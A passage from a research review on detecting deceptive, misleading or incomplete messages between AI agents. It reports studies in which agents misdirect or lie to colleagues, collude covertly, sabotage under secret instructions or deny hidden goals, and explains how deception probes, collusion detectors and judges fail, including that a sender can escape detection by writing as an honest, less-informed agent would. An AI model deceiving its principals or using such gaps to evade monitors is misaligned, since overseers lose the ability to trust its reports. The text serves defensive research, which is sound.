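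Careful reading alone may not be enough. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, teams progressed by 5.8 percentage points when the builder had a tool that estimated how much each suggested move would help, and by 1.4 without it. When the builder had Grice's maxims as a checklist but no tool, teams made almost no progress (−0.1 points). The tool helps with wrong instructions as well as unclear ones, so these figures don't show how much it helps with unclear ones alone. Still, they suggest that a receiver should respond to a high clarity score by asking the sender a question or testing the possible readings. Discarding the message would waste any useful information in it.

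### Misdirection that stays on topic

The detectors above check for text that diverts an agent from its task, but a sender can also mislead with a true statement that is relevant to the task.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives agents a reason to do this. Four employees of a simulated company each leave an AI agent to settle who will do what over the next two weeks. One of two data scientists, Alice or Carol, must join Bob on a search project, and the other must join Dan on a review of the company's experimentation platform. Private messages show that both women refuse to work with Bob because of harassment and sexist comments, and that both are badly underprepared for the review.

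The agents are told only to handle the staffing and to keep private matters private. When an agent turns down a project, Dan's agent, which chairs the discussion, presses it for "the actual obstacle". An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob must then give a false or misleading reason, reveal the private one, refuse to explain, or give way.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

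- 66 misdirected without making any specific false claim. They offered a true consideration as if it were their reason.
- 41 made at least one false claim, and some of them misdirected as well.
- 28 did neither. Most of these declined to explain.

One DeepSeek V4 Pro agent asked for the platform review, saying that Alice had already done two staged rollouts and would rather go deep on the platform this time. She had done the two rollouts, but in its reasoning the agent called this "a slight misdirection". The message is short, clear, polite and directly about what the group is discussing. Scoring its relevance to the task should therefore reveal very little, although no one has yet run A-Trust or an injection probe on these messages.

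In McCornack's terms misdirection violates Relation, but this message is irrelevant only to the narrow question Dan's agent asked, which was what the actual obstacle was. The reply gives a possible reason for the choice, but not the real one. A reader who doesn't know about Bob can't tell that. The judge model that labelled the messages could tell because it had the sending agent's private record, and a second check of that agent's reasoning had to confirm each case of misdirection.

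A message that gives a false reason could arguably also be classed as a false claim. Taraz and colleagues reserve that term for statements that contradict the agent's own information about matters such as skills, schedules and events. If false reasons were included, some of the 66 misdirecting messages would count as false claims, and misdirection might no longer be the more common of the two.

Closed models behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5 misdirected in 11 of 20 cases and made false claims in 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol misdirected in 7 and made false claims in 2. These counts are not strictly comparable with the others, because the models' full reasoning was not available to check.

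Taraz and colleagues also varied the confidentiality instruction. The percentages below are out of all 140 open-weight agents. An agent could reveal the private reason and still deceive.

| Instruction about private matters | Misdirection | False claim | No deception | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 21% | 38% | 71% |
| Keep them private (main test) | 47% | 29% | 20% | 29% |
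| Strong and specific | 41% | 28% | 21% | 1% |

Secrecy made deception more common, but well over half of the agents deceived even without being told to keep a secret. Telling agents never to lie on the employee's behalf didn't help. In a test with 100 agents, 38 misdirected with that instruction and 34 without it.

The agents' reasoning suggests why. About half of the misdirecting agents first raised a doubt about what they planned to write, then dismissed it, often by arguing that they weren't making anything up. A monitor that searched their reasoning for a stated intention to deceive would miss many of them.

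In a variation, Alice's agent could accept a colleague's request for 4pm, the only time Bob was free to meet, and then tell Bob that Alice had a prior commitment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs. In a control test without the wish to avoid Bob, agents usually suggested moving the colleague's meeting. The excuse is relevant, and anyone who checked Alice's calendar would presumably find the appointment there.

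These results all come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The scenario also gives the agents an unusually sympathetic reason to mislead. But the results show that misdirection can be common among current models without an attacker or any instruction to deceive.

### False alarms on ordinary writing

Some honest messages look more suspicious than these. *DriftNet* (2026) examines the 14 false alarms raised by its detector, which reads the record of an agent's whole run. Six came from coding and six from web work, while 209 harmless medical runs produced none. In the coding cases, routine security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection resembled what an intruder does after breaking in. The payroll team's agents would write about such operations every day. The detector gave 12 of the 14 a probability above 0.99, so raising the threshold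 a little would not have removed those 12.

None of these studies measures false alarms on terse or non-native writing. A-Trust's language score will flag non-native writing more or less by design, because it is trained to treat bad grammar and spelling as faults. Agents mostly write fluently, but they also pass on emails and notes from people who may not. Any score would probably rate the terse message "The long." as unclear, though it was accurate and the builder needed only one more detail.

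The nearest evidence on language comes from Dong and colleagues, who made a Chinese copy of AgentDojo. A probe trained only on English reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Chinese, and one trained only on Chinese reached 0.95 on English. These results are encouraging, but AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks attacks above harmless text. If an unfamiliar style shifted all the scores upwards, the AUROC could stay the same while a fixed threshold flagged many more harmless messages. Kale and Vishwanath saw scores shift between applications, though downwards, so anyone who deploys a detector should check its threshold on the kind of writing it will screen.

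### Whether the easy breaches are the harmful ones

Among planted instructions, the more harmful ones seem easier to detect. Hung and colleagues saw a link between attention and attack success. Kale and Vishwanath found that, for four of the six models, the attacks their probe missed in new applications were mostly ones the agent ignored. Plausibly, an instruction the model is about to follow leaves a stronger trace than one it ignores. A detector's overall miss rate may therefore overstate the harm done by the attacks it misses.

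There is no reason to expect breaches of different maxims to be equally harmful. How they rank is unsettled, but a rambling message is easy to notice and often does little beyond wasting tokens. By contrast, a team in *Trilemma* that accepted the misleading reasons would have given the platform review to someone who had privately predicted that she would fail to deliver it.

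## False messages: what the sender believes, what the reader knows and what is true

False claims gave A-Trust more trouble than irrelevant or unclear messages, with a false alarm rate of 33%. One difficulty is that a claim can be sincere and still wrong, or insincere and right by luck. Grice's maxim of Quality covers truth, belief and evidence, which gives a detector three separate tests:

- Belief: does the sender believe the claim?
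- Evidence: does the sender have adequate evidence for it?
- Truth: is the claim true?

Suppose the testing agent writes, "The test suite passes on the current version." Belief and truth can combine in four ways.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The sender believes it | Honest truth: the agent has read the latest log, which shows a pass | Honest error: the agent has read only the morning's log and doesn't know about the three failures since |
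| The sender believes it is false | Accidental truth: the agent has seen the failures and hides them, but a colleague has since fixed the parser | Lie: the agent has seen the failures and hides them, and the parser is still broken |

The evidence test is independent of the categories in this table. If the agent assumed a pass without opening a log, its message could be sincere and true and still breach Grice's maxim about evidence. A pure guess fits neither row, because the guesser has no settled belief.

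A false claim can also move to a different cell when another agent repeats it. If the coding agent believes the testing agent's lie, it may tell a release agent that the tests pass. This is an honest error, because the coding agent believes the claim and has the testing agent's report as evidence. Inspecting the coding agent for signs of dishonesty would find none.

### What each model's activations can show

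A model can compare a message with what it learned in training and with the rest of its context. If another agent writes that Canberra is in New Zealand, the reader's activations may reflect the conflict. If the agent misreports this afternoon's test run, the reader's activations can't reflect the conflict unless the test log is in the reader's context. When it isn't, the sender's activations may help, because an agent that has read the log and writes the opposite may be in a different internal state from one that reports honestly.

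| Case | Reader's activations | Sender's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a well-known fact | May show a conflict | May show disbelief |
| Lie about a new or private fact | Nothing to compare it with | May show disbelief |
| Honest error about a well-known fact | May show a conflict, if the reader knows better | No disbelief to find |
| Honest error about a new or private fact | Nothing to compare it with | No disbelief to find |
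| Accidental truth about a private fact | Nothing to compare it with | May show disbelief, though the claim is true |

In the fourth case neither model has the missing fact, so someone has to look at the log. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model may be wrong about an event that happened after its training data ends, and they would not expect a detector to notice the error.

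Reading the sender's activations also requires access to the sender's model. A company has that access for agents it runs on open-weight models, but not for another company's agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a partial workaround, which replays the record of a Gemini agent's work through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and applies a probe to the open model's activations. The probe ranked runs with falsification above others with an AUROC of 0.979. GLM processes only the record, so the probe presumably responds to a mismatch between what the agent did and what it said, not to Gemini's own disbelief.

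Despite its high AUROC, the probe also missed many falsifying runs when false alarms were kept rare. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs. With a threshold that flagged only 1%, it caught 18.9%.

### Probes that learn from instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced one of the best-known probes for strategic deception in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which builds on their method, describes the training as follows:

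1. Take a factual statement and insert it as the model's own reply, once after a system prompt that tells the model to be honest and once after one that tells it to be dishonest.
2. Record the activations at each token of the reply except the last five. This cuts the sentence off before the fact is complete, for example at "The blue whale is the...", so the probe can't learn from whether the fact is true.
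3. Fit a logistic regression, the kind of classifier that A-Trust uses, to predict which prompt the model received.

The two versions have the same reply and differ only in the instruction. The researchers hope that the instruction puts the model into a deceptive state and that the probe learns to detect that state, but the probe could equally learn to detect the instruction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and seven others from earlier work. They had three models answer questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the same models' correct answers as ordinary assistants. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says by default. The dataset contains 8,916 answers.

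Most probes did well in the first test. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but all the false answers and none of the true ones came with a role prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the same role prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. A second probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on role-play scenarios, fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. A probe that reads the model's activations at its answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

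An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true answers as more dishonest than false ones. One likely reason is that the true answer disobeys the role prompt. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means they mostly ranked the obedient but wrong answer as more honest. The exception scored 0.96 here but failed the other tests badly.

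The AutoTransform attack rewrites an agent's role description, so the agent is obeying its instructions when it introduces errors. A probe that tracks obedience could therefore rate the sabotaged agent as honest and another agent that ignores a bad instruction as dishonest.

Better training data seems to help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. The probe scored 0.98 when both answers had the same role prompt. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, but that is less impressive because they had designed the training data to remove that shortcut.

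*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies a model told when instructed to deceive with lies it told without such an instruction. The detector scored the instructed lies above a truthful answer in the same situation 90% to 100% of the time, but the uninstructed lies only 53% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A company would most need to catch the uninstructed lies in its own agents, since it can already see the instructions it gave them.

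### Probes for knowing falsehoods

The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They set aside intent and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They note that a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, so the term covers both cells in the bottom row of the belief and truth table. It doesn't cover true statements that mislead.

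Falsehoods fall into two kinds, depending on how anyone could establish what the model believes. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the model's context. If a testing agent claims to have run a security scan and its own record shows no scan, that record is enough to label the claim false. Identifying an introspective falsehood requires further knowledge about the model. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for example, the transcript doesn't reveal whether the denial is a lie.

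Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so nearly all the training relies on them. The dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false answer added at the end.

The monitor also uses the extra question when it checks an agent. After the agent acts, the monitor inserts the question and a denial into a copy of the conversation, so the agent in the real conversation never has to answer. The monitor then subtracts the probe's score for an admission from its score for the denial. A large difference suggests that the denial is a lie.

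Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also do something harmful. On one collection of such tasks, the best probe detected steps towards the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe for the largest Qwen model tested (397 billion parameters) caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than the open model Kimi K3 did by reading the actions.

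These agents had secret instructions to sabotage, so the probe might again have learned to detect the instruction. The design partly guards against this by counting the steps an agent took before it began the sabotage as harmless. The agent already had the instruction during those steps, so a probe that flagged every agent with the instruction would have produced false alarms. But the overall score combines those steps with steps from agents that never had the instruction.

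Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on lies that no instruction in the text revealed. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions could give the same denial of the same goal, true in one case and false in the other. In one such comparison, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which no reader could do from the transcript alone. Across the eight versions, five AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997, two were just above 0.8 and one was 0.63.

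A much simpler measure did about as well on these goals. It compares the probability that the model, when asked, admits a lie with the probability that it denies one. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the best-suited probe, so the more elaborate probe seems to add little here. On the sabotage tasks, though, the best probes beat this measure at a 1% false alarm rate.

### When the sender's belief is unclear

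A belief test assumes that the model has a belief. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that researchers can confidently label enough examples.

A false statement may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may also deceive without a plan. A detector that works on reflexive deception might miss planned deception, and vice versa.

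Role-play is another problem. In one scenario from MASK, a well-known honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It seems to have been writing fiction, and an author doesn't lie to readers by inventing a lying character. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK is also one of the sources of FIBS, so some of the lies in that training data may be fiction to the model.

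Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. They think its claim to be Qwen is better described as an honest mistake than a lie. By contrast, after a MASK scenario, telling the model "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always got it to say it was Gemini again.

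Hollinsworth and colleagues target falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, which makes examples easier to find. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but argue that all three problems recur in a new form, because whether a model states a falsehood knowingly still depends on what it believes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained one of the eight fine-tuned models to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If they are right, questioning an agent while it is behaving normally may not reveal what it will do later.

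Something similar may explain the lowest score, which came from the version with a hidden goal of underperforming in maths. A probe can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs, and a model may not have accurate beliefs about its own habits. This version's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behaviour.

### Collusion and what the probes detect

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) applied probes to whole groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. In their benchmark, NARCBench, some agents receive private instructions to coordinate against the group's task. A colluder that argues for an option it thinks is worse breaches Quality, but colluders can also coordinate without saying anything false.

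The method scores each agent with a probe and combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest. The best rule for combining them depends on how many agents collude and how strong each signal is. Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games, where one player signals the card count to another through innocent-looking table talk. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude Sonnet, which had only the transcripts and some examples from the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

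The results are weaker when agents have different jobs. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) reran the NARCBench probes, which averaged 0.993 on committees but 0.729 on scenarios such as a developer with three reviewers. Those scenarios look much more like the payroll team. Rose and colleagues also found that the probes transferred only partly to agents that began to collude without being told to.

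AcMAS, the detector from Xu and colleagues, learns what is normal from harmless runs alone, but they used examples of compromised agents to set its threshold. If h is an agent's activations at the end of a response, and μ is the average of such activations from normal runs, each scaled to length 1, then

divergence = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

An agent whose activations point the same way as the average gets a divergence near 0. Xu and colleagues flag any agent with a divergence above 0.12. In one test, lowering the threshold to 0.08 raised the false alarm rate to 12%, while raising the threshold to 0.16 made the detector miss 15% of the compromised agents.

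A high divergence does not show that an agent disbelieves its message. In some tests the attacker planted errors in an agent's memory, so the agent may have believed what it passed on. AcMAS still caught 93% to 95% of these agents. This could be an advantage, because a belief probe should miss them, but it is unclear what AcMAS is responding to.

Mohsin and Rahman's *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests whether collusion detectors pick up anything beyond the instruction to collude. In earlier tests, every colluder had received this instruction and no honest agent had, so a detector could succeed by recognising it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction plus a note that they had decided against it, and that then refused in private. The NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). The code for AcMAS is not public, so Mohsin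 and Rahman rebuilt its detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 76% of agents with a private but honest instruction, compared with 19% of agents without any extra instruction.

Training a probe with refusers among the honest examples seemed to solve the problem, with an AUROC of 1.00 between colluders and refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then scored the same messages with the instructions, private messages and refusal notes removed from the context, and the figure fell to 0.61. On two other models and on a code review task it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe had mostly been reading the prompt. (Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop.)

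The same objection applies to a result from Molinari and Bettineschi. They used a method that lists the words a model is disposed to say at a given layer, whether or not it says them. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had words of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on the list, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. Words of remorse appeared for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. The difference may not reflect guilt, because the honest agents were not told to collude. Agents that were told to collude and refused might have produced many of the same words.

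To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction to collude and told them they could choose whether to follow it. A probe trained on those who joined and those who refused reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. After the instruction was removed, the probe still separated colluders from the earlier refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations carry some trace of the choice. But the best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. If one committee in a hundred colluded, about 31% of the probe's alarms would be correct. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had honestly agreed on something in private, so it may partly detect agreement.

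They also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained on instructed colluders detected these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, which shows that it responds to more than the words of an instruction. It may still respond to a trace of the training text, since the fine-tuning used replies from earlier colluders.

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the probe is for. An operator who wrote the prompts learns little from a probe that detects them. But it is useful to detect an instruction that an attacker planted, as long as nobody treats the flag as proof that the agent obeyed.

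A probe may detect obedience, role prompts or instructions instead of deceit. The table lists four other possible confounds that researchers have tested for.

| What a detector may respond to | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the words are | Earlier examples in the context make the wrong answer the more likely one | The older lie probes range from AUROC 0.40 to 1.00 |
| What a character in the prompt believes | The prompt gives the character a false belief but doesn't tell it to voice the belief | They range from 0.00 to 1.00 |
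| The outcome of a vote | Score the discussion before anyone votes | A rule that only looks at votes falls from 0.99 to detecting nothing |
| Message length, speaking order and group size | Train a classifier on such facts alone | It scores 0.88 between colluders and ordinary agents, but 0.54 between colluders and refusers |

A probe that passes every known control may still fail to detect lies reliably. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on von Klinski and colleagues' tests for obedience, probability and a character's beliefs, but scored 0.17 when true and false answers shared a role prompt. They don't know what other factor caused the low score.

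### Evidence that only looks sound

All these probes concern what the sender believes. A sender can also believe a claim on bad evidence. The reader has a better chance of catching this, because the evidence in the message sometimes contradicts itself.

Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied this in *Trust, but Don't Verify* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. One source disagreed with the others. Pradhan and Goley varied whether that source made a bare claim, described a plausible method, added statistics, or used jargon from the wrong field. In one version, the method was plausible but the statistics were impossible.

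For example, the source might report that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The usual formula gives

width = 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

so the reported width of 0.06 points is nearly 60 times too narrow. A reader can work this out without any other source. When the models reviewed this claim on its own, each found the specific flaw at least 95% of the time.

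In the group discussion they mostly ignored it. Pradhan and Goley measured how far the dissenting source pulled the model away from the rest:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

A value of 0 means the model sided with the others, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

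Sometimes a model noticed the flaw and trusted the source anyway. In one trial, the others said about 82% and the source said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but settled on 52% to 55%, a reliance on the source of 0.82 to 0.91. In the customer discussions, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval 29% of the time and still endorsed the source in 48% of those cases. Opus questioned it 15% of the time and still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

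If an agent in that position passes the estimate on, it breaches the maxim about evidence by its own account. It may well believe the figure, so a probe for disbelief would detect nothing. The evidence test therefore differs from the other two, and it is no less important in a group where agents mostly repeat what they have read.

Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on the internal representations of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. One probe separated suitable methods from out-of-place jargon, and another separated valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe in one field and tested it in others. The method probe transferred, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92 on the two models, but the statistics probe stayed near chance (0.52 and 0.56). The models therefore seem to have a general representation of whether a method *sounds* right for the field, but not of whether the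 statistics are possible.

When a model saw only the claim, its activations separated valid from impossible statistics, with an average score across fields of about 0.87. That score overstates how well the probe detects impossible claims, because it counts a perfectly reversed ranking as perfect. A probe trained on public health claims ranked every impossible claim from the other two fields as more valid than every valid one, so a single threshold could not work in all three fields.

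Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the statistics makes them sceptical of everything, including valid evidence. Their figures show that Opus 4.5 was more selective. When the prompt asked it to verify that each source's numbers were consistent, its reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.24, but its reliance on valid ones fell by only 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, the falls were similar, at 0.15 and 0.17. A receiver could also review each claim separately before it reads the discussion, since the models found the flaw when they reviewed claims this way. It would still need a way to keep sound claims, because under the review prompt all six models also criticised every valid claim.

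## Messages that leave something out

The only fault in the testing agent's reply, "The full test suite passed this morning", is that it leaves out the three afternoon failures. A reader can't detect that omission from the message alone, whereas they can catch an impossible confidence interval by checking the numbers in the message.

Omissions are a particular problem for attention-based scores, because a missing fact has no token to receive weight. Leaving a sentence out does shift the other weights. If a sentence about the failures would have taken 10% of a head's weight, and nothing else changed, every remaining token's weight would be about 11% higher without it (1/0.9). But A-Trust only gets the shorter message, so it has nothing to compare those weights with.

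A model may still infer that something is missing from other text in its context, such as a question or a source document.

### Comparing two versions of a document

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very easy form of this task, one that a short conventional program could solve in every case. It gave 14 models both a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for exactly the missing items. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub.

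They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing items the model found with the share of its answers that were right. If ten lines are missing and a model names eight lines and gets six right, its F1 is 67%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2%. It did well on numbers (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but badly on code changes (30.9%), where no model scored above 40%.

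The models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a code change more than an ordinary extra line would.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the models struggled because attention has nothing to attend to in a gap. To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, which raised scores by a relative 35.7% on average. With the better of two placeholders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model can also use the placeholders to locate and count the gaps.

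These scores are now out of date. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild the benchmark from a written description and run it on a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, so attention does not always miss gaps, but it scored only 23% to 45% on code changes. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and current models may do better. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models.

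Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a detector works on agents' reports. A report is supposed to leave out most of its source, so a detector must also judge which missing facts matter.

### Model judges and clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies that harder problem in medicine. AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and a second model, the judge, often checks each note against the transcript.

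Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on an audited list drawn from the transcript, and the other had a single planted error. The error was an omission, such as a missing drug allergy, in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

They tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, gave a verdict or a score, and answered once or eight times. For each design, they measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

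Those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where they have no complete version of the same note to compare with. On single notes, the best design that gave a score caught 8.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete notes. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness caught 40% to 42% of the omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

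Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector. Letting the judge reason helped more, raising one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between those and omissions remained.

The main results come from one family of GPT models. Two designs that were rerun with a Gemini judge showed the same gap (0.95 and 0.96 against 0.55 and 0.68). One of these designs did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%.

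Physicians may not have this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the task and material differed from those in the clinical-note study, which had no human comparison of its own.

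### Turning an omission into a series of checks

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced it with questions about particular facts:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest by clinical importance.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
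4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that tells a reasoning model to list the facts and check them within one answer. The table compares both methods with the best of the designs that gave a score. The last column is calculated from their figures with the formula used for A-Trust.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Critical omissions detected | Flags that are right, if 5% of notes have an omission |
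|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | Not reported | 6% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | 32% |
| Single list-and-check prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | 24% |

The false alarm rates for the two new methods are rough because they rest on three and seven flags among 112 complete notes. Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The separate checks cost about ten times as much per note as the single prompt ($0.45 against $0.046). The single prompt returns only a score, while the separate checks identify the missing fact, so a receiver would know what to ask for.

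With the list alone, the judge still gave one overall score and ordered 63% of pairs with omissions correctly, up from 57%. When it gave a separate verdict on each fact, it ordered 79% correctly.

How a system combines the verdicts also matters. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On notes that Fox and colleagues had held back, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%. DECOR also averages over a weighted list of facts, so it may have the same weakness when the context is long. Its triple weight for central facts would reduce the problem but not remove it.

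Checking a note for listed facts does little to catch false ones, because adding a fabrication doesn't remove any listed fact from the note. Scoring notes by the share of listed facts present put only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content in the right order, worse than all eight original designs. This is fairly good evidence that false statements (Quality) and omissions (part of Quantity) need separate checks.

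Neither method reliably catches an omission when the deleted fact also appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor may record a finding under the examination and mention it again in the assessment. In 57 pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement and left a restatement like this. The separate checks caught none of these omissions, and the single prompt caught four.

In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full dataset, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look, so the omission could matter even if the note is arguably complete. An agent could similarly leave a failed test out of its summary and mention it only on page nine.

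The thresholds also produced more false alarms on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, where the rate rose to 22.4% for the separate checks and 44.2% for the single prompt. Real notes leave out many facts that a list would include. Some of the flags may also have been correct, because the earlier audit that cleared the notes could have missed omissions. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone using the method on agents' reports would need to set a new threshold based on those reports.

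### When the receiver doesn't have the source

The judges in these studies had the full source, which receivers often lack. What a receiver can do about an omission depends on who has the missing fact.

| Who has the fact | In the payroll example | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver | The test log is in the coding agent's context | List the results in the log and look for each in the reply |
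| Someone else, or a record | The log is on a server and the coding agent hasn't opened it | Open the log, then check the reply against it |
| Only the sender | The testing agent ran the tests in a temporary environment that kept no log | Ask the sender, or run the tests again |

A receiver without the source can still use its own question to list what the reply should cover. To decide whether to merge the parser, the coding agent needs to know which version the tests covered and whether any test has failed since. "The full test suite passed this morning" answers neither question, so the coding agent can tell that the reply is incomplete even though it doesn't know the missing facts. The gaps are a good reason to ask, but they don't show whether the sender is honest, because an honest agent that had not rerun the tests might leave the same ones.

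Now suppose that the afternoon run left no log, and compare two situations:

- The testing agent ran the suite this morning and hasn't run it since.
- The testing agent ran it again this afternoon, saw three failures and decided to hide them.

In both, it writes, "The full test suite passed this morning." The coding agent has asked the same question and read the same earlier messages. Any score computed on its side has the form

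score = f(message, receiver's context)

Looking inside the receiver's model doesn't help, because its attention weights and activations are computed from the same two inputs. Identical inputs produce identical scores, so any threshold flags both messages or neither. (If the score has a random element, its distribution is the same in both situations.) Over many such pairs, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5, even with a better detector or more training data.

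The same argument applies to a lie about a private fact, which can match an honest report word for word. But a later check could expose the lie. The testing agent's statement is true in both situations, so checking it would find nothing false in either message.

A score can still be useful on average. If one in ten replies with this wording came from an agent hiding a failure, 10% would be the right estimate for each. Agents that withhold facts may also tend to write differently, perhaps more vaguely, and a detector could learn the difference. But a sender can avoid detection by writing what an honest agent with less information would write.

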